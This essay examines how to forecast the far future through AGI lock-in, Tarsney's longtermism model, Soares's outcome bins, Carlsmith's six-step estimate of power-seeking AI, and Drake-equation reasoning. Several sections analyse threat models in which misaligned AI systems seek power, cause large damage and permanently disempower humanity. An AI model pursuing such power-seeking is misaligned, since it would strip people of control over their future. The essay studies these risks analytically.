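Some facts constrain a civilisation whatever it discovers. If nothing can travel faster than light, nobody who leaves the Earth today can be more than 10,000 light-years away in 10,000 years. The far edge of the Milky Way is at least 130,000 light-years from us, so our descendants can't have settled the whole galaxy by the year 12,000. This prediction about human history relies on a tested law that applies to every technology, so it would fail only if physicists were wrong about that law.

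The essay *What might we infer about optimized futures?* argues that civilisations with very different aims will all want faster computers, stronger materials and cheaper energy. If they keep improving these until they reach the limits of physics, their technologies may end up much alike. We could then predict some broad features of an advanced civilisation without knowing the path it took. The essay estimates that computers could reach their limits within about 250 years if present growth continues.

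That estimate is the sort of extrapolation Masrani warns about. The claim that technology will eventually reach some limit is safer, because it doesn't depend on the date or on present physics being complete, but it also tells us less. If future physicists find that the real limits lie far beyond the ones we know, that claim will still hold, but everything we calculated from the known limits will be wrong.

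The known physical limits also leave very different futures possible. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers two ways of settling space. In one, people live on Earth-like planets, with an average of 300 million people per star. In the other, civilisations surround stars with computers that run simulated minds, and each star supports the equivalent of 10²⁵ human lives. As far as anyone knows, both are physically possible, though the second population is about 30 quadrillion times larger. Known physical limits also don't settle whether the simulated minds would be happy, or whether they would have experiences at all. Soares's bins depend on these questions, so physical limits don't help us much in choosing between the bins.

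### Could the future stop changing?

Popper's argument would be much weaker if new knowledge stopped changing society. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss how this could happen. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They call it lock-in when an important feature of the future goes from being uncertain to being largely settled.

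Such an institution would first have to preserve its values, which it could do by storing them in digital minds and keeping many copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance that a majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. The copies would have to be far apart, since a single meteorite could destroy all the copies in one building.

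The institution's AI systems would also have to keep following the stored values as they learned about the world, so the proposal is to restart them regularly from a well-tested state. For difficult decisions, the institution could wake several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways, and let them debate the answer. Finally, the institution would need enough military and economic power to stop anyone from overthrowing it.

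Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that the AI systems would keep their values. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. A follower of Popper would object that to claim no future idea will change these systems' minds is to make a prediction about future knowledge. The institution could protect itself against such changes by banning philosophy, or even by halting technological progress. That would make it more predictable but less able to deal with surprises such as the arrival of aliens.

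History gives little reason to expect any regime to last forever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past regimes fell because of foreign invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders, and that a world government run by AGI could avoid all of these. They may be right, but removing one cause of change doesn't always make a regime last much longer. They cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

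They also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If society has the same small chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. On this view, we could be more confident that society will be stable in a million years than in a thousand, but we still wouldn't know which state it would be in.

*AGI and Lock-in* mainly claims that stable institutions are feasible, which leaves open whether anyone will build one. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists other routes to permanent effects, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. It describes several of these mechanisms as fairly likely to appear within our lifetimes, but does not express great confidence that they will.

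Soares's forecasts for misaligned AI rely on this kind of lock-in. However, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution's builders know how to give AI systems the goals they intend. If builders can't do that, their AI system might also be worse at preserving its own goals, at least at first.

### How quickly do the effects of an action fade?

Without a guarantee of lock-in, the effects of anything we do now may be undone. Tarsney has modelled this. He accepts that some unimportant effects last a very long time, such as those of burying a corrosion-proof object deep underground, but he wants to know whether we can make an important difference that lasts.

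He compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The second is reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. The model counts only the benefits of the second after those thousand years have passed. Its expected value is

$$EV = p \int_0^{t_f} \Big[v_e + v_s\, n\big((t - t_l)s\big)\Big]\, e^{-rt}\, dt$$

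*p* is how much the money raises the probability that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now, which is time zero in the model. The bracket gives the value of that civilisation at time *t*, which is the value produced on Earth, *v<sub>e</sub>*, plus the value produced around each settled star, *v<sub>s</sub>*, multiplied by the number of settled stars. The settlers set out at time *t<sub>l</sub>* and spread in all directions at speed *s*, and *n* is the number of stars within the distance they have covered. At *t<sub>f</sub>* the universe can no longer support life.

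The last factor makes the effect fade. Tarsney supposes that "exogenous nullifying events" happen at an average rate of *r* per year. Some are catastrophes that destroy the civilisation we saved. Others replace the one we failed to save, for example when another intelligent species evolves on Earth or aliens arrive. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether we spent the money. The probability that none has happened by time *t* is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

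| Input | Tarsney's value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of survival, *p* | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | A guess that humanity could add one percentage point by devoting all its work to survival for 1,000 years, scaled down to $1 million |
| Value on Earth, *v<sub>e</sub>* | 6 billion healthy years of life per year | Roughly what the Earth produces today |
| Value per star, *v<sub>s</sub>* | 300 million healthy years of life per year | A guess, which he calls more than a little arbitrary |
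| Speed of settlement, *s* | A tenth of the speed of light | Studies of interstellar travel, rounded down |
| Start of settlement, *t<sub>l</sub>* | 1,000 years from now | A guess that makes little difference |
| End of the period, *t<sub>f</sub>* | 10¹⁴ years | When astronomers expect the last stars to burn out |
| Number of stars, *n* | 200 billion in the Milky Way, fewer per unit of space beyond | Astronomy |
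| Rate of nullifying events, *r* | No single value | He tries a wide range |

The astronomical inputs are the best supported but, apart from the number of nearby stars, matter least. He has no estimate of *r*, the most important input. The next table gives the value of the survival project as a multiple of the public health project's value. The last column assumes that humans never leave the Solar System and that the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years.

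| *r* per year | One event every | If humans settle space | If they never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The survival project is the better choice if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year, or one event every 7,400 years. If humans never settle space, it is better only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one event every 83 million years. We can check the second threshold. The money adds an expected 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion, or 0.00012, healthy years of life per year. At that rate, adding 10,000 healthy years takes 83 million years.

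If humans settle space, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. Over much of the range of *r*, making it ten times smaller therefore makes the project about ten thousand times more valuable. Small differences of opinion about how stable civilisations are can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

Popper's problem arises again here. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks that worry us today were unimaginable a century ago, because they come from technologies that didn't exist yet. The same could be true of the dangers to a civilisation in 50,000 years. He holds *r* constant partly to keep the model simple and partly to avoid assuming that the dangers will pass.

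We could respond by spreading our credence over several values of *r*, but the optimistic, low values then largely determine the result, which favours the survival project. Suppose we think one event every thousand years and one every million years are equally likely. The chance of getting through 10,000 years without an event is about 0.005% in the first case and 99% in the second, so the average is about 50%. Averaging the two rates first would give less than 1%.

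Tarsney shows that even small probabilities of optimistic assumptions can favour the survival project. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans will settle space and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or lower. The survival project is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health project. If they add a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ lives, it is worth about 158 billion times as much. But nearly all of that value comes from a combination of assumptions that they think has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, and even if it is true, the $1 million is very unlikely to make any difference. Tarsney worries that it may be fanatical to let such tiny probabilities decide what we do, although he thinks the case for longtermism survives if we simply maximise expected value.

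The small credences are guesses. An anonymous reviewer told Tarsney that they might give the scenario with 10²⁵ lives per star a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He considers that overconfident, but accepts that the evidence doesn't clearly prove it wrong, and he invites readers to try their own numbers. With the reviewer's number, the survival project is again worth about 47 times as much as the public health project. If either of the one-in-a-thousand credences is also lowered to one in 100,000, the survival project is worth only about half as much as the public health project. No forecaster has a record we could use to judge whether one in a thousand or one in 100,000 is closer to the truth.

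## What does dividing the possibilities into cases achieve?

Tarsney makes his comparison by multiplying a few guesses together. Defenders of this kind of calculation see that as an advantage, because anyone can find the guess that matters and argue about it. Soares's figures for a world where humans never build superintelligence are a good test of that defence, since he divides the scenario into cases and gives enough numbers for anyone to redo the calculation.

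### Redoing Soares's sum

Soares divides the scenario according to who ends up controlling the part of the universe that humans could have reached. He gives a weight of 0.5 to an evolved alien species, 0.3 to a misaligned AI that aliens built, and 0.2 to humans. These weights fit his 4:1 odds that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower us. Each controller also has a row of odds over the bins, running from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia. (Strong Dystopia gets less than 0.5% in every row, so we can treat it as zero.)

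- Aliens: 1 : 1 : 40 : 20 : 25 : 5
- Misaligned AI: 0 : 0 : 0 : 1 : 9 : 0
- Humans: 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1

The law of total probability tells us how to combine the rows. If the cases *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on form a partition, the probability of any outcome *B* is

$$P(B) = \sum_i P(B|A_i)\,P(A_i)$$

In words, we multiply the probability of the outcome in each case by the weight of that case, and add up the results. We first have to turn the odds into probabilities by dividing each entry by its row's total, which is 92 for aliens, 10 for AI and 73 for humans. For Weak Dystopia, the sum is then

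$$0.5 \times \tfrac{5}{92} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{0}{10} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{73} \approx 0.030$$

The table gives the same calculation for every bin. Its last column uses a different row for misaligned AI, proposed by a commenter on the essay.

| Bin | Aliens (weight 0.5) | Misaligned AI (0.3) | Humans (0.2) | Combined | Combined, with the commenter's AI row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 1.1% | 0% | 13.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
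| Weak Utopia | 1.1% | 0% | 68.5% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Pretty Good | 43.5% | 0% | 2.7% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Conscious Meh | 21.7% | 10% | 6.8% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Unconscious Meh | 27.2% | 90% | 6.8% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| Weak Dystopia | 5.4% | 0% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 12.0% |

Bensinger rounded the combined odds to 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1, which is within about a percentage point of the exact answer for every outcome. It is easy to get this calculation wrong by applying the weights to the raw odds without first converting each row to probabilities. That mistake would make Pretty Good the most likely outcome, at 32%, only because Soares happened to use bigger numbers in the alien row.

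Two of his guesses don't quite match. He thinks a third of advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, but his weights imply that if something from another world overpowers us, there is a 37.5% chance that it is an AI. The difference could be because AIs spread further than the species that built them, or he may just have rounded. It hardly affects the result, since using exactly a third would lower Unconscious Meh from 42% to 40%.

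### Changing one row

The commenter expected more harm from misaligned AI than Soares did, and gave 10% to Conscious Meh, 60% to Unconscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia. If we substitute these numbers into the sum and change nothing else, the chance of a Weak Dystopia rises from about 3% to about 12%.

Several of Soares's conclusions still hold. Unconscious Meh is still the most likely bin. The chance of a future that is at least Pretty Good is still 40%, because both he and the commenter think misaligned AI has almost no chance of producing one. The chance of Strong Utopia is still 3%, so his argument that humanity would lose a great deal by giving up superintelligence is no weaker.

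His guess that even Weak Dystopias are fairly rare holds up less well, since 3% is about one future in 33 and 12% is about one in eight. The two rows also differ on how often a misaligned AI would leave the universe worse than empty, which is almost never in Soares's row and three times in ten in the commenter's. This difference matters a lot to anyone trying to decide whether an AI takeover would be worse than a universe without life.

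The probability of a good future depends on a different guess, the weight on human control. If we double that weight to 0.4 and shrink the other two in proportion, the chance of a future that is at least Pretty Good rises from 40% to 51%.

### Finding the disagreement

If two people had given only their final probabilities for Weak Dystopia, 3% and 12%, they might have argued about the probability of aliens, the value of an empty universe or the nature of consciousness without finding out where they differed. With the sum written out, they can see that they agree about aliens and humans and disagree only about what a misaligned AI would do. They can then discuss, for example, whether such an AI would have any reason to create minds that suffer.

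The sum also shows how much each guess can matter, because changing an outcome's probability in one row changes the total by that amount multiplied by the row's weight. The commenter raised Weak Dystopia by 30 points in a row with a weight of 0.3, so the total rose by nine points. Even if misaligned AI were certain to produce a Weak Dystopia, the total would be only 33%.

Dividing the possibilities into cases shows that some combinations of beliefs are inconsistent. The combined probability is a weighted average of the figures in the rows, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. The highest figure for Weak Dystopia in Soares's rows is 5.4%, so accepting those rows while putting the overall chance at 10% is incoherent, whatever the weights. This is a practical version of the first of the four tests, and a reader can apply it in a few minutes without any view about aliens.

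But all of this concerns only how the numbers relate to each other. If Soares and his readers shared the same wrong idea about alien minds, the arithmetic would still be correct and they would see nothing to dispute. The critic in the comments could accept every calculation and still ask where the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 came from.

### Where do the weights come from?

The probabilities could come from rough judgement, as they often do elsewhere. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public debate, compares warnings about AI to those given before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 by engineers who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that risk managers commonly have to derive imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative opinions, and that they have no alternative when they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also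 a choice.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for proper statistics before deciding, though it is less useful for choosing between two sets of weights. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the difference between the two cases as one of degree, but it is a large difference. The shuttle had already flown 24 times, and the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas nobody has examined an alien civilisation.

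Another answer is to use no judgement and apply the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to think any one more likely than the others. This works well for dice, because the faces are physically alike and we have seen a great many throws. Without such symmetry, the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities. If we give Soares's seven bins equal weights, the two Meh bins together get 2/7, or 29%. If we merge those two into one bin, which is reasonable for anyone who isn't interested in consciousness, it gets 1/6, or 17%.

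Measuring a continuous quantity doesn't help. In a well-known philosophical puzzle, a factory makes cubes, and all we know is that their sides are between 0 and 2 cm long. We want the probability that the next cube has sides of 1 cm or less. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If we treat all face areas between 0 and 4 cm² as equally likely, it is 1/4, because only a quarter of that range is at or below 1 cm². If we use volume, it is 1/8. The cubes and our knowledge of them are the same in all three calculations.

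The same thing happens with the most important number in Tarsney's model, the rate of events that wipe out the effects of what we do now. Assuming humans settle space, his survival project beats his public health project if such events happen less often than once every 7,400 years. Suppose we know only that they happen between once every thousand and once every million years.

| What we treat as equally likely | Probability that the survival project is better |
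|---|---|
| Every average gap between events, in years | 99% |
| Every order of magnitude | 71% |
| Every rate per year | 13% |

Each row is a natural way to be neutral, but the project has a 99% chance of being better under one and a 13% chance under another, so there is no single neutral starting point. Some philosophers conclude that we should hold a range of probabilities instead of one.

People may also lean towards equal shares without meaning to. Psychologists use the term "partition dependence" for estimates that change with how the cases are divided. Suppose, in an invented example, that a forecaster thinks a Weak Dystopia has a 3% chance, but the number she writes down is a third of the way from there to an equal share. If she fills in all seven bins, she will write about 7%. If she is asked only whether the future will be worse than an empty universe, there are two cases, and she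 will write about 19%. One way to check for this is to ask her both questions a few weeks apart. If her answers differ a lot, the way the cases were divided has affected both.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A partition has to cover every possibility. Soares's bins do, because they divide a single scale of value from best to worst, and every future falls somewhere on it. His list of who might be in control is less clearly complete. Its three weights add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a future that several powers share, one that nothing controls, or anything stranger.

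The usual remedy is a catch-all, a case that covers every possibility nobody has thought of. If we give it 10% and scale the other weights down to fit, the chance of a Weak Dystopia could be anywhere between 2.7% and 12.7%, because we don't know what happens in that case. A catch-all of that size could change the answer as much as the commenter's row did.

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a famous forecast that included a catch-all. He wrote that the Sun could not keep the Earth habitable for many million years longer, unless it had some source of energy then unknown. He had considered the sources physicists knew about, such as the heat a ball of gas gives off as it shrinks. The Sun in fact runs on nuclear fusion and will shine for about another five billion years. Kelvin was right to allow for an unknown source, but he could not have worked out how probable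 it was or what would follow if it existed.

That second difficulty affects how we learn from evidence, because Bayes' theorem needs the probability of the evidence under every case, including the catch-all. The earlier astronomer had a 10% prior for life and found a gas that appears on 80% of living planets and 5% of lifeless ones. Suppose she now sets aside 10% for some lifeless process that no chemist has imagined, which leaves 80% for the lifeless processes she knows. If the unknown process produces the gas 5% of the time, her credence in life after finding the gas is 64%, as before, but if it produces the gas 80% of the time, her credence is 40%. She can't tell which figure is right without knowing what the process is.

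She can still compare the cases she has thought of. After finding the gas, life is twice as likely as the known lifeless processes, whatever she assumes about unknown processes. Similarly, someone who gives up on covering every possible far future can still say that one described future is more likely than another.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Even a complete list of cases may rest on faulty reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the expert may have applied it badly, or there may be a slip in the arithmetic. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, the law of total probability gives

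$$P(X) = P(X|A)\,P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

The expert supplies only the first factor, *P*(*X*|*A*). When that number is extremely small, the second half of the formula can account for nearly all of the total probability.

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had published no odds for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument behind that figure is fatally flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it is. Both numbers are invented, and the first is optimistic. The overall risk is then about 10⁻¹², which is still tiny but 10²⁸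 times the original figure. It would barely change if the original figure were 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰.

We can reduce the risk in the second half of the formula by finding another argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. For the collider, physicists could point out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. Independent arguments about superintelligence are much harder to find, since most arguments about it start from the same few ideas about goals and power.

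Model error affects probabilities in the middle of the range less than those near zero or one. If an argument gives 40%, but there is a 10% chance that it is worthless and the real probability is 50%, the overall probability is 41%. Most of Soares's estimates are in this middle range. Those he writes as "about zero", such as the chance that a misaligned AI would produce a Pretty Good future, are less reliable.

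Soares does allow for model error in one place. He gives odds of 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient, but these odds leave out a one-in-four chance that his models contain huge mistakes. If they do, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. Including that chance makes the overall probability 25% to 50% for odds of 1:2, and 19% to 44% for odds of 1:3.

If a one-in-four chance of huge mistakes also applied to Soares's whole sum for unboosted humans, the chance of a Weak Dystopia would be between 2% and 27%, a range that easily includes the commenter's 12%. The two would have a real disagreement about misaligned AI, but it would be smaller than Soares's doubts about his own models.

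### Carlsmith's six steps

Soares's sum averages over alternative cases, while other forecasts multiply the probabilities of steps that all have to happen. The best-known example in AI is Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humans and ruin the long-term future.

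He is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And they understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

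| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
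| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each figure. At the third step, for instance, he expects it to be very hard to make a powerful system completely free of unwanted power-seeking, but thinks it may be much easier to make one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. At the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humans losing control of the world.

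He treated the result as tentative. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and when he used low and high values for every step, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, a year after publishing the report, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The product is so sensitive because a proportional change in any step changes the answer by the same proportion. In Soares's sum, a mistake in one row can change the total by no more than that row's weight. A chain has no such limit, and mistakes in the same direction compound. If we raise each of Carlsmith's steps by ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%), the product is about 13%. If we lower each by ten points, it is 1.6%, an eightfold difference. Yet few people could say with confidence that their credence in such a claim is 40% and not 50%.

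The chain is still useful for locating disagreements. Someone who is certain of the first two steps but agrees with Carlsmith about the rest gets just under 10%. So anyone whose estimate is much higher must either disagree with him about at least one of the last four steps or expect a catastrophe that doesn't follow the chain. The same applies to his own later figure, so expecting AI to arrive sooner can't fully explain it.

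Dividing the possibilities into cases can also expose small inconsistencies. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version with three steps and assigns them 65%, 35% and 20%. This version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers everything in the longer version and its probability should be at least as high. But the product is 4.6%, slightly less than 5.1%. The inconsistency is too small to matter in practice, and Carlsmith warns that small differences are just noise, but readers couldn't have found it if he had only written "about 5%".

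### The multiple stage fallacy

Many readers thought 5% was too low, and some blamed the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already warned against it in *the multiple stage fallacy*. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him a 2% chance. An even chance at each stage would give 1.6%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

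Nothing is wrong with multiplying as such. For any three stages *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃,

$$P(\text{all three}) = P(S_1) \times P(S_2|S_1) \times P(S_3|S_1 \text{ and } S_2)$$

is always true, and longer chains follow the same pattern. The trouble is in the numbers people put in. The first error on Yudkowsky's list, which the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is to forget the conditions. By the time a candidate reaches the sixth stage he has survived five, and we should think much better of his chances than we did at the start.

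An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, in which case he passes each of six stages with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that he is weak, in which case he passes each with a probability of 40%. Before the race, his chance of passing any particular stage is 50%. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But his real chance of passing all six is

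$$0.2 \times 0.9^6 + 0.8 \times 0.4^6 \approx 0.11$$

which is seven times higher. If he gets through the first five stages, he is almost certainly strong, and his chance of passing the sixth is 87%.

Caution can also cause errors, by making people reluctant to give any step a high probability. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website that explains technical ideas, says people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence are especially prone to this. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That corresponded to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. Someone who had learned to distrust probabilities as high as 90% would have found it hard to give the second figure. If we never go above 90% for any step, the probability of a chain of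 20 steps can't come to more than about 12%, even if each step is really 99% likely and the true answer is 82%.

Carlsmith lists both of these errors among the possible biases in his own estimate. He adds that the conclusion may be true even if some of the steps are false, for example if someone builds dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, and says he might add a percentage point or two for such cases.

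But he also defends the method. Compressing an argument into a few steps, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. Some events do have many requirements, and a bias in one way of estimating doesn't show that another way is better.

He does seem to have thought about the conditions, since he says the fourth step becomes much more probable once he supposes that the second and third are true. The shorter version also gives about 5%, although it has fewer steps at which caution could lower the result. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because he wrote the shorter version after getting used to the longer one and tried to keep his numbers consistent. A better test would be to give the two versions to different groups of people who had seen neither. If the group with six steps gave much lower answers, we would know that the format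 affected the result, but not which group was closer to the truth.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a long list of alternative routes to an event can make it look too likely. If we give each of ten independent routes a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens comes out at 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the correct figure is 18%.

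Soares reasons this way when he explains why he thinks most alien species survive their own AI. He has no detailed argument, but says a species could be better prepared than humans are in a decent number of separate ways, such as being smarter or having a hive mind that doesn't need to rush. Each is plausible, and a reader who gives them all a moderate probability will agree with him. A sceptic could list the things that any species has to get right to survive, give those moderate probabilities too, and conclude that hardly any species survive.

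## What can observation tell us about alien civilisations?

Nobody can check Soares's guess that most alien species survive their own AI. But astronomers can look for civilisations that have changed their surroundings enough for us to notice, and geologists can find out how quickly life began on Earth, the only planet known to have it. Their findings give us some idea of how common aliens are and how far away they might be.

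### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

The astronomer Frank Drake proposed an equation for *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

*R*<sub>\*</sub> is the number of stars that form each year, *f<sub>p</sub>* is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n<sub>e</sub>* is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. Life begins on a fraction *f<sub>l</sub>* of the habitable planets, and intelligence evolves on a fraction *f<sub>i</sub>* of the planets with life. We could detect a fraction *f<sub>c</sub>* of the intelligent species, for an average of *L* years each.

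People usually multiply their best guesses for each factor. Published estimates run from 0.0003 civilisations to 100 million, and nearly two-thirds are above 100. If any of those higher estimates were right, the galaxy would almost certainly contain other civilisations, yet nobody has found any. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

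*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from treating guesses about uncertain factors as if they were certain. It gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises around any given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of there being none is *e*<sup>−100</sup>, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

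They then had a computer draw each factor at random from its range many times. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws, because no factor can be more than twice its best guess, but any of them can be far smaller. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 and the rest are 0.1, the product is a thousand times smaller than if all nine were 0.1. We should then expect only 0.1 civilisations, and the galaxy has a 90% chance of being empty.

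Half of the draws give fewer than about nine civilisations, but the average is still 100 because some give thousands. So multiplying best guesses gives the right probability for a single star, just as it can for a single chain of events like Carlsmith's. It fails for 100 billion stars because they all share the same unknown factors, so a factor that is tiny for one star is tiny for all of them.

### Are we alone?

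Sandberg and colleagues applied this idea to the real equation in two ways. First, they picked a published estimate at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied them together, and repeated this many times. In 30% of the runs, the result was below one civilisation per galaxy. In 10%, it was below one per ten billion galaxies, which would probably leave us alone in the observable universe.

They also made their own estimates of how uncertain each factor is. For most factors they spread their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude in a range, such as 100 to 10 billion years for *L*. For the rate at which life originates, they instead took one origin per habitable planet as the middle value, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Chemists don't know how life began, and the chance that molecules randomly assemble into a structure falls exponentially with the structure's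 size, so even moderate uncertainty about how complicated the first step was makes the rate uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

The table shows their credence that we are alone, before and after taking account of various failures to find anyone.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
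| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

We have learned little from listening for signals because we have searched so little of the galaxy. By one estimate, someone with equipment like ours could pick up our ordinary transmissions from only about 60 light-years away. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, since most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around ten million years, a small fraction of its age. But it is strong only if we would have noticed them. If there is an even chance that we would have missed the settlers however many there were, we calculate that the 85% falls to about 53%.

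Most of the 38% comes from the standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. If we change only that standard deviation, the prior probability that we are alone in the observable universe falls to about 10% at ten orders of magnitude and about 1% at five, also by our own calculations. Sandberg and colleagues make a good case that an empty universe shouldn't astonish anyone who admits how little we know about the origin of life. Their percentages are much less secure, because they depend on a judgement about how many orders of magnitude our uncertainty spans.

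Their calculation also weakens a gloomy argument about our own future, which explains the silence by supposing that technological civilisations soon destroy themselves. Self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain it, since a galaxy with a million civilisations would still have 10,000 if 99% of them died out. And when we learn that a product is small, we should mostly lower our estimate of the factor we were least sure of. In their model, the various observations cut the median estimate of *f<sub>l</sub>*, the fraction of suitable planets where life arises, by a factor of between seven and 10³⁷, but never cut the median estimate of *L*, the time for which civilisations stay detectable, by more than about half. The silence is therefore only weak evidence about how many civilisations die out, from AI or anything else.

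### Life's early start on Earth

We could narrow the most uncertain factor if we knew how easily life begins. Life left traces on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans. This may not mean that life starts easily, although many people have concluded that it does. People took nearly four billion years to evolve. If evolution usually needs that long, anyone who wonders about the origin of life must live on a planet where it started early, even if such planets are extremely rare.

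Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how strongly life's early start supports a high rate of origin once this objection is taken into account. They assume that life is equally likely to start at any moment while a planet is suitable, at an average rate of λ per billion years, so the probability that it has started after *t* billion years is 1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If λ is very large, an early start was almost certain. If λ is tiny, then given that we exist, life was equally likely to have started at any time that left us long enough to evolve. On their optimistic assumptions, life could have started at any time in a three-billion-year period and took at most 0.2 billion years. With a tiny λ, the probability of such an early start is 0.2/3, or one in 15, so the evidence favours a very high rate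 over a very low one by 15 to 1. On more cautious assumptions, life took up to 0.8 of an available 0.9 billion years, and the odds are only about 1.1 to 1.

What we should believe after seeing fifteen-to-one evidence still depends on the prior. An earlier analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded with 95% confidence that life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, objected that they had treated every percentage from 0 to 100 as equally likely beforehand. That prior already gives an 87% chance that the figure is above 13%, so the evidence only moved them from 87% to 95%.

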